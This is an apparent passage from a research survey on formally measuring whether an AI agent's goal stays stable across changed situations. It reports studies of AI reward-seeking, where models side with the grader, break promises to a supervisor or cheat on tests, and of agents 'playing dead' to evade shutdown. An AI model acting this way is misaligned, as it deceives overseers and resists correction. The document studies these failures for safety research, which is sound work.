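The difference also appears in experiments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856. Measuring lengths with the ℓ1 norm instead of ℓ2 raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

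In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the original reward was 0.90 for a version with potential shaping, 1.26 for one with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The order is right, but the first distance should have been 0. They suspect that sampling noise always pushes the estimate upwards. An estimate like this can rank candidate goals, but it couldn't show whether a goal had changed slightly or not at all.

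### Behaviour leaves several goals possible

STARC compares two reward functions that are already written down. A trained agent has no written reward function, so we would have to infer one from its behaviour, which usually fits more than one reward function. Researchers call this partial identifiability.

How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its reward function depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works this out in detail. An agent that always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best. In the corridor, it would go right and stay there whether it was maximising R or the version with a bonus for moving. Reward functions that share this best policy can be up to about 0.53 apart on the STARC scale.

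An agent that makes mistakes in a known pattern reveals more about its reward function. If it chooses actions by a softmax, the frequency of each action shows how much better one action is than another. Skalse and Abate prove that this behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so the inferred reward has a STARC distance of 0 from the true one in that environment.

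This encouraging result requires us to know exactly how the agent chooses. A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), finds that very mild errors in the assumed pattern of choice can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate have human behaviour in mind, but nobody knows exactly how a trained neural network chooses either.

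Another of their theorems bears on the argument's fourth premise, that a small change in outputs shows the goal is unchanged. If one corridor agent has the reward 0.01 · R, another has −0.01 · R, and both choose by a softmax with a temperature of 1, then on the left the first moves right 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. The agents behave almost identically, but their goals are at the maximum STARC distance of 1.

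Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises for every continuous rule for turning rewards into policies. For any difference in behaviour, however small, some pair of reward functions at distance 1 produces policies that differ by less. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because adding a large potential-shaping term can make the rewards as large as we like without changing how they rank policies.

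The agents in this example barely prefer one place to the other, and an agent that picks the same action 99% of the time would be much harder to confuse with its opposite. The theorem still shows that we can't, in general, infer nearly the same objective from nearly the same behaviour. That inference would need an added assumption about how strongly the agent acts on its preferences.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

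We can also measure how well a proposed goal predicts what a system does, using maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) illustrates MEG with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and we propose that its goal is to get the cheese.

For every level of success the mouse could have, MEG constructs the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the proposed goal and a degree of competence. MEG then picks the constructed policy that best predicts the mouse's actual moves and compares it with pure guessing:

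MEG = average log probability of the moves under the best such policy − average log probability under guessing.

Here, the best policy goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the set of constructed policies stays the same. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from where the cheese is.

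If we don't know the goal, a program can search a class of utility functions (functions that score outcomes, as rewards do) for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. But someone has to specify which of the system's variables count as decisions and which outcomes the goal might concern, and these choices can determine the answer. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the specified outcomes omit the one the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running various policies in the environment, so recorded behaviour alone isn't enough.

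The goal that best predicts an agent's behavior may not be the one the agent learned from. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a windy grid world with a cliff, in which the rewarded area covered between one and four squares. As the area grew, the score for the true reward fell, because a larger area is easier to reach and reaching it is therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the best goal in a wider class stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

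MEG also measures prediction only in situations where someone has observed the system. In the longer corridor from before, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" would get the same score on the training episodes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that checking predictions after deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

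### Separating what a grader rewards from what users want

As with the coin at the end of the corridor, different goals can produce the same behaviour in a language model. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, normally rewarding what users and developers want. A model that tries to help the user then gives the same answers as one that tries to get a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these goals by changing what the model believes the grader rewards and what it believes users and developers want, then observing which it follows. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

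To change a model's beliefs, the researchers continue its training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treat a false claim as fact. Putting the claim in the prompt works less well, because a capable model may disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

At first, the researchers used documents to give a model one belief at a time, for example that the grader prefers a certain coding style. This didn't work even on models trained to please one particular party. These models shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, because they inferred that the party they were trained to please must want the same thing.

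The researchers therefore gave each model two opposed beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measurement is

gap = (how often the first copy uses f) − (how often the second copy uses f).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferred style. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so the model has no description of AI behavior to imitate. Neither style, such as single or double quotation marks, makes the code better.

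The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), first tests the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always showed that each version favoured the party it was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points for one of the styles. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader, but it could also be a flaw in the method.

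They then examined four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes.

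The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the job. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards finishing the job and the leadership wants honesty, and the other has learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
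|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy that believed in an honest grader kept its promise 91% of the time, but comparing it with the other copy shows that this honesty depended heavily on what the model thought the grader wanted. Testing only the first of these copies would have missed that dependence. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

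Finally, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. For one, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

This is the best available example of separating two goals that normally lead to the same behaviour, and it works on large language models rather than maze agents. However, it doesn't fully describe a model's goal. It compares only the parties named in the documents, so some other goal could matter more than any of them. It also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. The rise during training comes from a single run. And because the researchers had to adjust the documents extensively to get reliable results, a gap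 of zero in a new model might mean only that the model hadn't adopted the beliefs.

### The same two goals in another environment

The STARC distances for the two-place corridor all used a discount factor of γ = 0.5. If γ rises to 0.9 while R and its shaped version stay the same, the standard form of R becomes (10, −10) and that of the shaped reward becomes (−30, 30). The distance between them rises from 0 to 1. An agent with the shaped reward now prefers the left, because the penalty of 4 points per step on the right adds up to more than the 6 points it gets for moving there.

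The reversal happens at γ = 0.6. It would happen at 0.501 if the right had a potential of 1,000 instead of 10. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor can have this effect, as long as the agent's actions affect where it ends up. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under the old factor can be at distance 1 under the new one.

A change in how the environment responds to actions can do the same. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to step right moves directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for the direct step and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so the agent behaves the same way under either. On a dry floor, the agent always moves directly right, so the first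 function rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

These theorems describe worst cases, and assumptions about the reward can exclude some of them. If rewards depend only on the state and the chosen action, not on where the agent lands, the two reward functions for the slippery floor are no longer possible. But the assumption helps only if the agent's actual goal satisfies it, and behaviour in one environment may not show whether it does.

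Skalse and colleagues recommend using the environment where the reward will be applied, which makes sense when a designer knows that environment in advance. But a claim that a goal stayed the same while circumstances changed involves at least two environments, and STARC doesn't determine which to use. We could also require agreement in every environment, a much stricter standard under which "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" were different goals from the start.

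The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" have a STARC distance of 0 in Hubinger and colleagues' training mazes, where every door is red and nothing else is. The distance can be large in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

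## Measuring the distance between two situations

To claim that a goal survives small changes in circumstances, we also need to measure how much the circumstances have changed. The ℓ2 norm is a poor measure because it puts a game frame with a brighter room further from the original than one with a moved coin. A better distance would be small when a change doesn't affect the task and large when it does. The most developed candidate compares what can happen in each situation and ignores what the situations look like.

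### States with the same future

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. This is very strict. If an action reaches a rewarding state with probability 0.50 from one state and 0.51 from another, the two are not bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. One common version is

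d(s, s′) = the maximum over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ].

R is the reward, γ the discount factor and P(s, a) the distribution of next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, but the cost of moving probability from one state to another is now d itself rather than a norm. The definition refers to itself, so we compute it in rounds, starting with a distance of 0 everywhere and applying the formula again and again. Each round takes in one more step of the future. (Other versions shrink the reward term so that distances stay between 0 and 1.)

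Suppose the agent in the coin game has a coin one step to its left. It can step left or right, and either step ends the episode. Stepping onto the coin earns 1 and stepping away earns 0. If someone brightens the whole frame, both actions earn what they did before and the episode still ends, so the distance from the original situation is 0. If the coin is one step to the right instead, stepping left earns 0 rather than 1, and the distance is 1.

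| Change to the frame | ℓ2 distance | Bisimulation distance, reward for the coin | Bisimulation distance, reward for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin moves to the other side | 6.1 | 1 | 0 |

The metric compares two situations action by action, not only by their value, because a good player earns 1 wherever the coin is. Later differences count for less. If the agent had to walk another 20 steps down a passage before the step that collects the coin, the distance between the two coin positions would be γ²⁰, which is 0.82 for γ = 0.99 and 0.12 for γ = 0.9.

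The metric also supports something like a certificate. If two states are a distance d apart under the metric, the optimal value of any action differs between them by at most d, so if the best action leads by more than 2d in one state, it is also the best action in the other. No such guarantee holds for the ℓ2 norm. The guarantee covers only which action is optimal in the new state, and a trained network may choose a different one.

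The larger difficulty is that someone must choose a reward function before the metric can measure anything, so this distance between situations already depends on a goal. As the last column of the table shows, if the reward is for going right, moving the coin changes nothing, and the distance is 0.

### Learning the metric from images

Ferns and colleagues compute the distance from a complete list of states, which an agent with a camera can't obtain. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to turn images into short vectors whose distances match the bisimulation distances. In the paper's motivating example, two pictures of a road should get the same vector if the road bends the same way and the other cars are in the same places, even if the clouds and types of car differ. When unrelated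 videos played behind a simulated robot, agents trained this way did substantially better than agents that learned to reconstruct the whole picture.

Later work makes it less clear how much the metric itself helps. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, prove that the exact metric assigns distance 0 to observations that differ only in noise, provided the noise evolves independently and never affects the reward. They also compared five methods that approximate such metrics, using 370 task configurations. When they isolated the part of training that fits the distances, it improved noise filtering only marginally. Much of the success of one leading method came from learning to predict its own next representation and from normalising its features. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests a new method based on the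 same idea against moving backgrounds, changing body colours and a shifting camera.

A learned metric is also limited by the gaps in its training data. The rewards recorded in CoinRun's training levels do not show that moving the coin matters. A network could fit every bisimulation distance in those levels and still assign distance 0 between a situation with the coin moved and the same situation with the coin in its usual place.

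### Comparing two environments

The metric extends to states in different environments, with each environment using its own rewards and transition probabilities. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use this to bound what an agent loses when it moves. Match every state of the new environment with an old state whose action the agent copies, and let D be the largest distance within any pair. Then

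regret in the new environment ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) · D + ((1 + γ) / (1 − γ)) · regret in the old one,

where regret is the loss from the worst starting state. With γ = 0.99, the two factors are 200 and 199. An agent that was optimal before and moves by D = 0.001 loses at most 0.2. In tests on small random environments with γ up to 0.9, the bound always held, whereas an earlier measure of the distance between environments sometimes fell below the actual regret. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, most of their bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

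This is close to what a defender of the smoothness argument wants, a limit on how much can go wrong per unit of change in the situation. It also treats the moved coin correctly, because it gives no guarantee for an agent that has only seen the coin at 10. In the corridor from 0 to 10, suppose each move covers one unit and the coin earns 1. With the agent at 5 and the coin at 3, two moves to the left earn the reward. Two moves to the left never earn it in any training state, where the coin is at 10, so every training state is at least γ away from this one. The bound then permits a loss of 198 when the agent has only 1 to lose, so it guarantees nothing.

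### Does an agent that shuts down keep shutting down?

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that is safe in one setting is also safe in a similar one. They focus on one part of safety, not resisting shutdown, because an agent that seeks power for almost any purpose has a reason to keep running. Their model contains a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave once it enters, and they ask whether the agent reaches that set and how soon.

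Their first case concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. A policy is within ε of optimal if, from every starting state, its total reward is less than ε below that of an optimal policy. They compare two environments by finding each state's nearest counterpart in the other environment, measured by bisimulation distance, and taking the largest of these distances.

Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in one environment reaches a safe state in at most N expected steps. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is some δ > 0 such that, in any second environment closer than δ to the first, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 expected steps. The result assumes that each safe state in the second environment is more than √δ away from every state that is not safe.

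The central step of the proof shows that if the distance between two transition distributions is small, their probabilities are nearly equal. Suppose δ is 0.0001, so that different states are at least 0.01 apart. Each unit of probability moved between states then adds at least 0.01 to the distance between the distributions, so a distance of 0.0001 allows at most 0.01 of the probability to move. The expected time to shutdown therefore changes little.

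The theorem doesn't establish how small δ must be, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, so it shuts down after 100 steps on average. If the chance falls by 0.0001, the average rises to about 101. For the proof to guarantee accuracy to within 0.0001, √δ must be about 0.0001, so δ must be about 0.00000001.

### Playing dead

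The result is false without the condition on safe states. Gunter and colleagues show this by adding a state that closely imitates shutdown. In the real shutdown state, the agent earns nothing and never leaves. In the imitation, one action earns a tiny reward η and has a probability η of returning the agent to normal operation, while every other action earns nothing and leaves it where it is. They then redirect every route that led to real shutdown so that it leads to the imitation.

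With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.0001, the two states are at most about 0.001 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that keeps trying to leave the imitation stays there for 10,000 steps on average, then resumes its earlier behavior. We can bring the two environments arbitrarily close by making η smaller, and the agent still never shuts down. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead", after digital organisms in evolution experiments that behaved similarly.

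The example is somewhat artificial, because after the redirection no policy could reach real shutdown. But leaving the old routes open wouldn't solve the problem, because the imitation gives slightly more than zero reward, so an agent that maximises reward would choose it over real shutdown.

This happens because of discounting. A difference that appears after 10,000 steps barely affects the metric, but "never leaves" is a claim about the entire future. The separation condition rules out such imitations, but someone has to check it in the new environment, which requires knowing a lot about deployment in advance.

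Gunter and colleagues point out that the definition of safety is also weak. If we give every step in any environment a small chance of forced shutdown, the environment satisfies the definition for some large N. An agent could resist shutdown for a while, do harm, and still count as safe because it eventually stops.

For the argument about goals, the important limitation is that the theorem assumes a known reward. Gunter and colleagues state that their model doesn't avoid goal misgeneralisation. The theorem covers only policies that are nearly optimal for the stated reward in the new environment, which excludes an agent that runs past a moved coin. They suggest that the result could still help with agents that pursue some other objective, even one that doesn't reflect our values, as long as we know what it is and it encourages shutdown.

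### A bound for a fixed network

Their second case concerns how quickly a fixed policy's probability of eventually shutting down can fall when the environment changes. The policy could be a language model, for example. This case needs no reward function and no assumption that the agent is good at anything. Each state combines an embedding, which is the vector that one of the model's layers produces for the current input, with facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the tokens the model can emit.

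Smoothness enters through a number b, which limits how fast the token probabilities change as the embedding moves. With n states, the size of a change in the environment is

½ · n · b · (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the transition probabilities).

For small enough changes, the probability of shutting down falls by less than K times this size, where

K = (1 / (1 − λ)) · (1 + 1 / (1 − λ)) · (number of safe states).

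Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions among states from which shutdown is still possible. Loosely, it is the share of undecided runs that remain undecided after one more step. With one safe state, K is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99, so slow shutdowns are much harder to protect. The bound rules out sudden drops in safety but not sudden improvements, which can happen when a small change opens an exit from a state that had none.

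This is the closest thing to a theorem that derives safe behaviour from a smooth network. With 1,000 states, b = 1, λ = 0.9 and one safe state, moving each embedding by 0.001 and leaving the transition probabilities alone gives a change of size 500. The bound then allows the probability of shutdown to fall by 55,000. Since a probability can't fall by more than 1, the bound guarantees nothing in this example.

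A better proof could tighten this bound. The factor n appears because the proof bounds every transition separately. But if the model's token probabilities at one state shift by a total of 0.001, the probabilities of the next states can't shift by more than that in total, however many states there are. Bounding the total shift replaces ½ · n · b with b and lowers the bound in the example to 110. To keep the fall below 0.1, the average embedding would have to move by less than about a millionth.

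The usefulness of the result then depends on b. Gunter and colleagues write that one can efficiently compute the policy's largest gradient from the network's specification. This is optimistic, because exact Lipschitz constants are so hard to compute. The bound of 10^264 from Newhouse and colleagues covers a whole transformer in a different norm, so we can't simply substitute it for b, but a value anywhere near it would make the result useless. Measuring the gradient at many test inputs would give a far smaller number, but the result would then be an estimate rather than a guarantee.

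The estimate might still be useful. Gunter and colleagues have in mind settings where developers make test inputs resemble deployment inputs so that a model can't detect when someone is watching it. They also suggest testing whether models that meet their conditions resist small changes in practice, even where the proven bound is too weak to guarantee it.

### Distances based on what people notice

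Other distances are meant to capture meaning more directly. For images, one option is to measure how different two pictures look to people. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines a change as small if a human can't perceive it, and approximates human perception with LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network. The changes that count as small under this distance include nearly all of the usual small changes in pixel values, as well as slight spatial distortions, such as harmless shifts that a pixel norm would count as large.

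The network that measures the distance may itself have adversarial examples. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines how well such distances withstand imperceptible changes. *R-LPIPS* (2023) built a more robust version of LPIPS and used it to limit attacks on a classifier that had been trained for perceptual robustness. The classifier held up fairly well against attacks limited by the original LPIPS but was highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the new version, even though both distances are meant to approximate human perception.

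A perceptual distance relies on people's knowledge of what looks alike, so even a perfect one would not measure how much a difference matters to a goal. New wallpaper, for example, is obvious but usually irrelevant. An onion left on a kitchen counter is easy to overlook, yet changes of that kind made the Overcooked agents lose most of their score.

### Distances inside the model

For text, the natural candidate is the distance between embeddings, measured either in a straight line or by the angle between the vectors. Gunter and colleagues expect semantically similar inputs to lie close together, so a reworded request would count as a small change. The measure uses what the model has already learned, so it takes little compute and works for any input.

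It also makes the measure circular. If a model has not learned that a difference matters, its embeddings need not show that difference. The CoinRun agent's features apparently didn't represent the coin, so a frame with a moved coin would have almost the same embedding as the original. The RoBERTa models that often gave the same answer after an antonym replaced a word may also have failed to represent the change. We could take embeddings from a separate, better model, but b describes how the agent responds to its *own* embeddings, so the bound would no longer apply.

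More capable models raise the opposite problem. Gunter and colleagues expect that as a model gets better at distinguishing tests from real use, its embeddings of the two will grow further apart. The bound would then weaken where a guarantee would be most valuable, though developers could at least detect this by measuring the distances.

### Counting the mechanisms that changed

A causal model describes an environment as a set of variables, each produced from its direct causes by its own mechanism. One mechanism places the coin, another sets the lighting, and a third turns both into an image. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) assumes that only some of these mechanisms change between environments, and it uses a score that counts how many do. Moving the coin and brightening the room each count as a change of size 1.

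Counting changed mechanisms makes many realistic shifts small, which no norm does. But the count doesn't distinguish the shifts that matter from those that don't, and it depends on how someone has drawn the causal model. For example, a worn camera that adds noise to every pixel could count as one changed mechanism or thousands.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) treat a shift such as moving an object as a change to a single variable. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent with low regret under every shift of this type, and every random mixture of them, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Lower regret implies a more accurate model. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any such shift.

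The proof shows how to infer the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose that option A is normally better than option B by 1 point, but that after some intervention B is better by an unknown amount g. If the intervention happens with probability q, then as q rises the agent switches from A to B when (1 − q) · 1 = q · g, so a switch at q = 0.25 means that g is 3. Enough such switching points determine the causal relations among all the variables that affect the agent's utility.

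This theorem is about competence, and it assumes that we know the agent's utility function, that someone tells the agent what has changed, and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment before the utility is determined. An agent that wants to reach the right-hand end can meet the condition without learning anything about coins, because the coin's position doesn't affect its utility.

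Full robustness is also a demanding requirement. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many goals, but leaves open exactly how much causal knowledge they need. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) treats it as unrealistic to expect a general agent's world model to hold everywhere, and instead studies how to certify an agent for specific tasks.

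A shift that changes only one mechanism can make an agent's behaviour impossible to predict. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. The AI then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything anyone could have observed before. In one, A now works for 80% of patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. If the AI knows only that some mechanism has changed, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

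The range narrows with more knowledge, such as observations of the agent in several environments, data on the new patients, or known causal structure. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for the intended goal. They calculate a lower bound on how much better the AI expects A to be than B after the change, on a scale from −1 to 1. The bound is −0.4 if the AI's goal is the intended one. It drops to −0.64 if the AI has a proxy that indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment really succeeds. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the bound is −1, which rules nothing out.

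## What a definition of a stable objective would have to contain

To claim that an agent's goal is stable, we need a rule that links changes in its situation to changes in its goal. No standard rule exists. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that current testing has no general criterion for whether an agent has kept its goal. It describes the measures that recent papers propose as early and non-standardised. The definition below is a construction for testing ideas about what a standard would need, not an established standard itself.

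### A candidate definition

The definition has four parts:

1. A set of situations, with a distance d_S(s, s′) between any two of them. A situation is an environment together with the instructions the system has received.
2. A procedure G that assigns the system a goal G(s) in each situation, written as a reward function.
3. A distance d_G(R, R′) between goals.
4. A function ω(r), which gives the largest change of goal between situations at most r apart:

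ω(r) = the supremum of d_G(G(s), G(s′)) over all s and s′ with d_S(s, s′) ≤ r.

A supremum is the smallest number that no value in a set exceeds, which for a finite set is the maximum. Mathematicians call a function like ω a modulus of continuity. The condition that uses ω resembles the Lipschitz condition on a network's outputs, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, but its symbols all stand for different things.

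| Lipschitz condition | Candidate definition |
|---|---|
| x, a list of input numbers | s, a situation |
| ‖x − x′‖, the change in those numbers | d_S(s, s′), the change in circumstances |
| f(x), the network's output | G(s), the goal assigned to the system |
| ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, the change in output | d_G(G(s), G(s′)), the change of goal |
| L, one number for all distances | ω(r), a separate limit for each distance |

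The network computes f, so engineers can limit L by changing its weights. G is a procedure that observers apply to the network, and no weight matrix corresponds to G.

Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as a map that gives a policy for every shift in its environment. In one of their examples, an AI that answers questions about the weather learns that a wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". Its answers about wind should then change, although it is still trying to answer correctly. The candidate definition extends this map by assigning a goal to each policy, so a change of policy need not count as a change of goal.

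A function ω(r) describes sudden changes in an agent's goal better than a single constant L does. Suppose the agent's possible instructions fall into two groups that are 0.5 apart. The goal is the same throughout each group, but the two groups have opposite goals, at the maximum distance of 1. Then ω(r) is 0 for r below 0.5 and 1 for r of 0.5 or more. The smallest constant that covers this case is L = 2, which would allow the goal to change by 0.2 between instructions 0.1 apart, even though it doesn't change over that distance.

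STARC, the distance based on how reward functions rank policies, compares two goals within one environment, but stability involves several environments. One solution is to compute the STARC distance in every environment in the set and define d_G as the largest of these distances. In the corridor with only two places, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" have distance 0 when the coin is on the right and distance 1 when it is on the left, so d_G is 1.

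### What the definition has to do

Two reward functions that rank all policies identically should count as the same goal. STARC meets this requirement, but measures of change in a system's output do not. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) put the language model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 rounds of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted combination of changes in the meaning, statistical distribution, format and vocabulary of the model's answers. On programming tasks, the quality of the answers rose by 18.3%, and the index averaged 0.320, below its alarm threshold of 0.44. Part of that score presumably came from the model writing better code for the same purpose.

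The index also barely separated good behaviour from bad. It averaged 0.354 on questions that test truthfulness, only slightly more than on programming tasks. Yet the model broke the researchers' constraints 170 times on the truthfulness questions and never on the programming tasks. More than half of those violations involved fabrication.

A definition must also separate a change of goal from a loss of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's score with what its own abilities would allow:

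goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose random actions score 10, the agent scores 40, the agent would score 50 if it fully used its abilities, and a perfect agent would score 100. The agent's goal-directedness is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75, although its score is only a third of the way from random to perfect.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could achieve by testing the necessary skills separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first record how accurately it estimates the height of a single block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Most models did worse on some tasks than such simulations predicted, often because they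 took too few measurements.

If an agent can still run and jump after the coin is moved, but its goal-directedness towards the coin has dropped, lost skill is not a good explanation for the drop. The agent could be pursuing another goal or simply making less effort, and the measure of goal-directedness does not show which.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to control for difficulty. The researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate mazes, and its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger or had more walls. They then reflected, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped the start with the destination, none of which makes a maze harder. The agent's performance did not change significantly. A maze and its transformed version are therefore useful for checking a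 procedure G, which should report almost no change of goal between them.

The same study shows how easily G could overestimate a weak attraction. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. When the maze had two equally short routes and the useless key was on one of them, the agent picked it up in 67% of runs. Even a very weak attraction to keys could decide between equally good routes. If G inferred goals from those choices alone, it could identify collecting keys as the agent's main goal.

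The distance r must be large enough to include the changes that deployment will bring. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the dangerous kind of shift using the share of levels on which the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour. This share is α in training and β in deployment, and the paper focuses mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. We cannot infer anything about such a shift from ω(r) if r only connects training levels to one another.

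Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) show in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* how much the choice of situations matters. They asked five language models to make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, such as which of two countries has better "vibes" or which of two outcomes is preferable. Some questions came without context, and others were part of a task such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Changing the task affected the choices far more than rewording the question did. They also used these choices to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another. These rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of 2 to 1 into about 5 to 1.

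An evaluator who only reworded questions would therefore have greatly overestimated how stable these preferences are. But a model writing a Reddit post may choose what suits Reddit, so its choices there need not show what it would pursue as an agent. The broad ordering of different kinds of outcomes also held across tasks.

We also want a limit on regret under the intended goal. Because STARC distances are sound, a small d_G between two goals limits how much an agent can lose under one by pursuing the other. But ω(r) compares the system's goals only with each other, so it limits regret under the intended goal only if we also know how far one of them is from that goal.

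Finally, evaluators must be able to estimate ω from tests. Testing only some pairs of situations can miss the largest change, making the estimate too low. Noise makes it too high, because the estimate is the largest change measured. For example, if an agent's goal is the same in 1,000 pairs of situations, but each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest measured change will be about 0.16. Reflected and rotated mazes could show how much of an estimate is noise.

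### Four difficult agents

An agent with one button for going left and another for going right might always press the right-hand button. Its outputs never change, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If G may assign it the goal "press the right-hand button", its goal never changes either, and the definition counts the agent as perfectly stable even though it ignores its inputs.

Suppose instead that G may assign only goals about outcomes, and someone swaps the wires so that the right-hand button leads left. G now assigns the agent the goal "reach the right end" before the swap and "reach the left end" afterwards. These goals are opposites, so ω reaches its maximum of 1 even though the agent's outputs do not change.

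We should instead conclude that this agent has no goal. The measure of goal-directedness from MacDermott and colleagues supports this if we apply it to both wirings together. If each wiring occurs half the time, the agent goes right in half the cases, so the hypothesis that it wants to reach the right end predicts its choices no better than guessing, and its score for that goal is 0. G must therefore be able to return "no goal", and ω should not count such an agent as stable.

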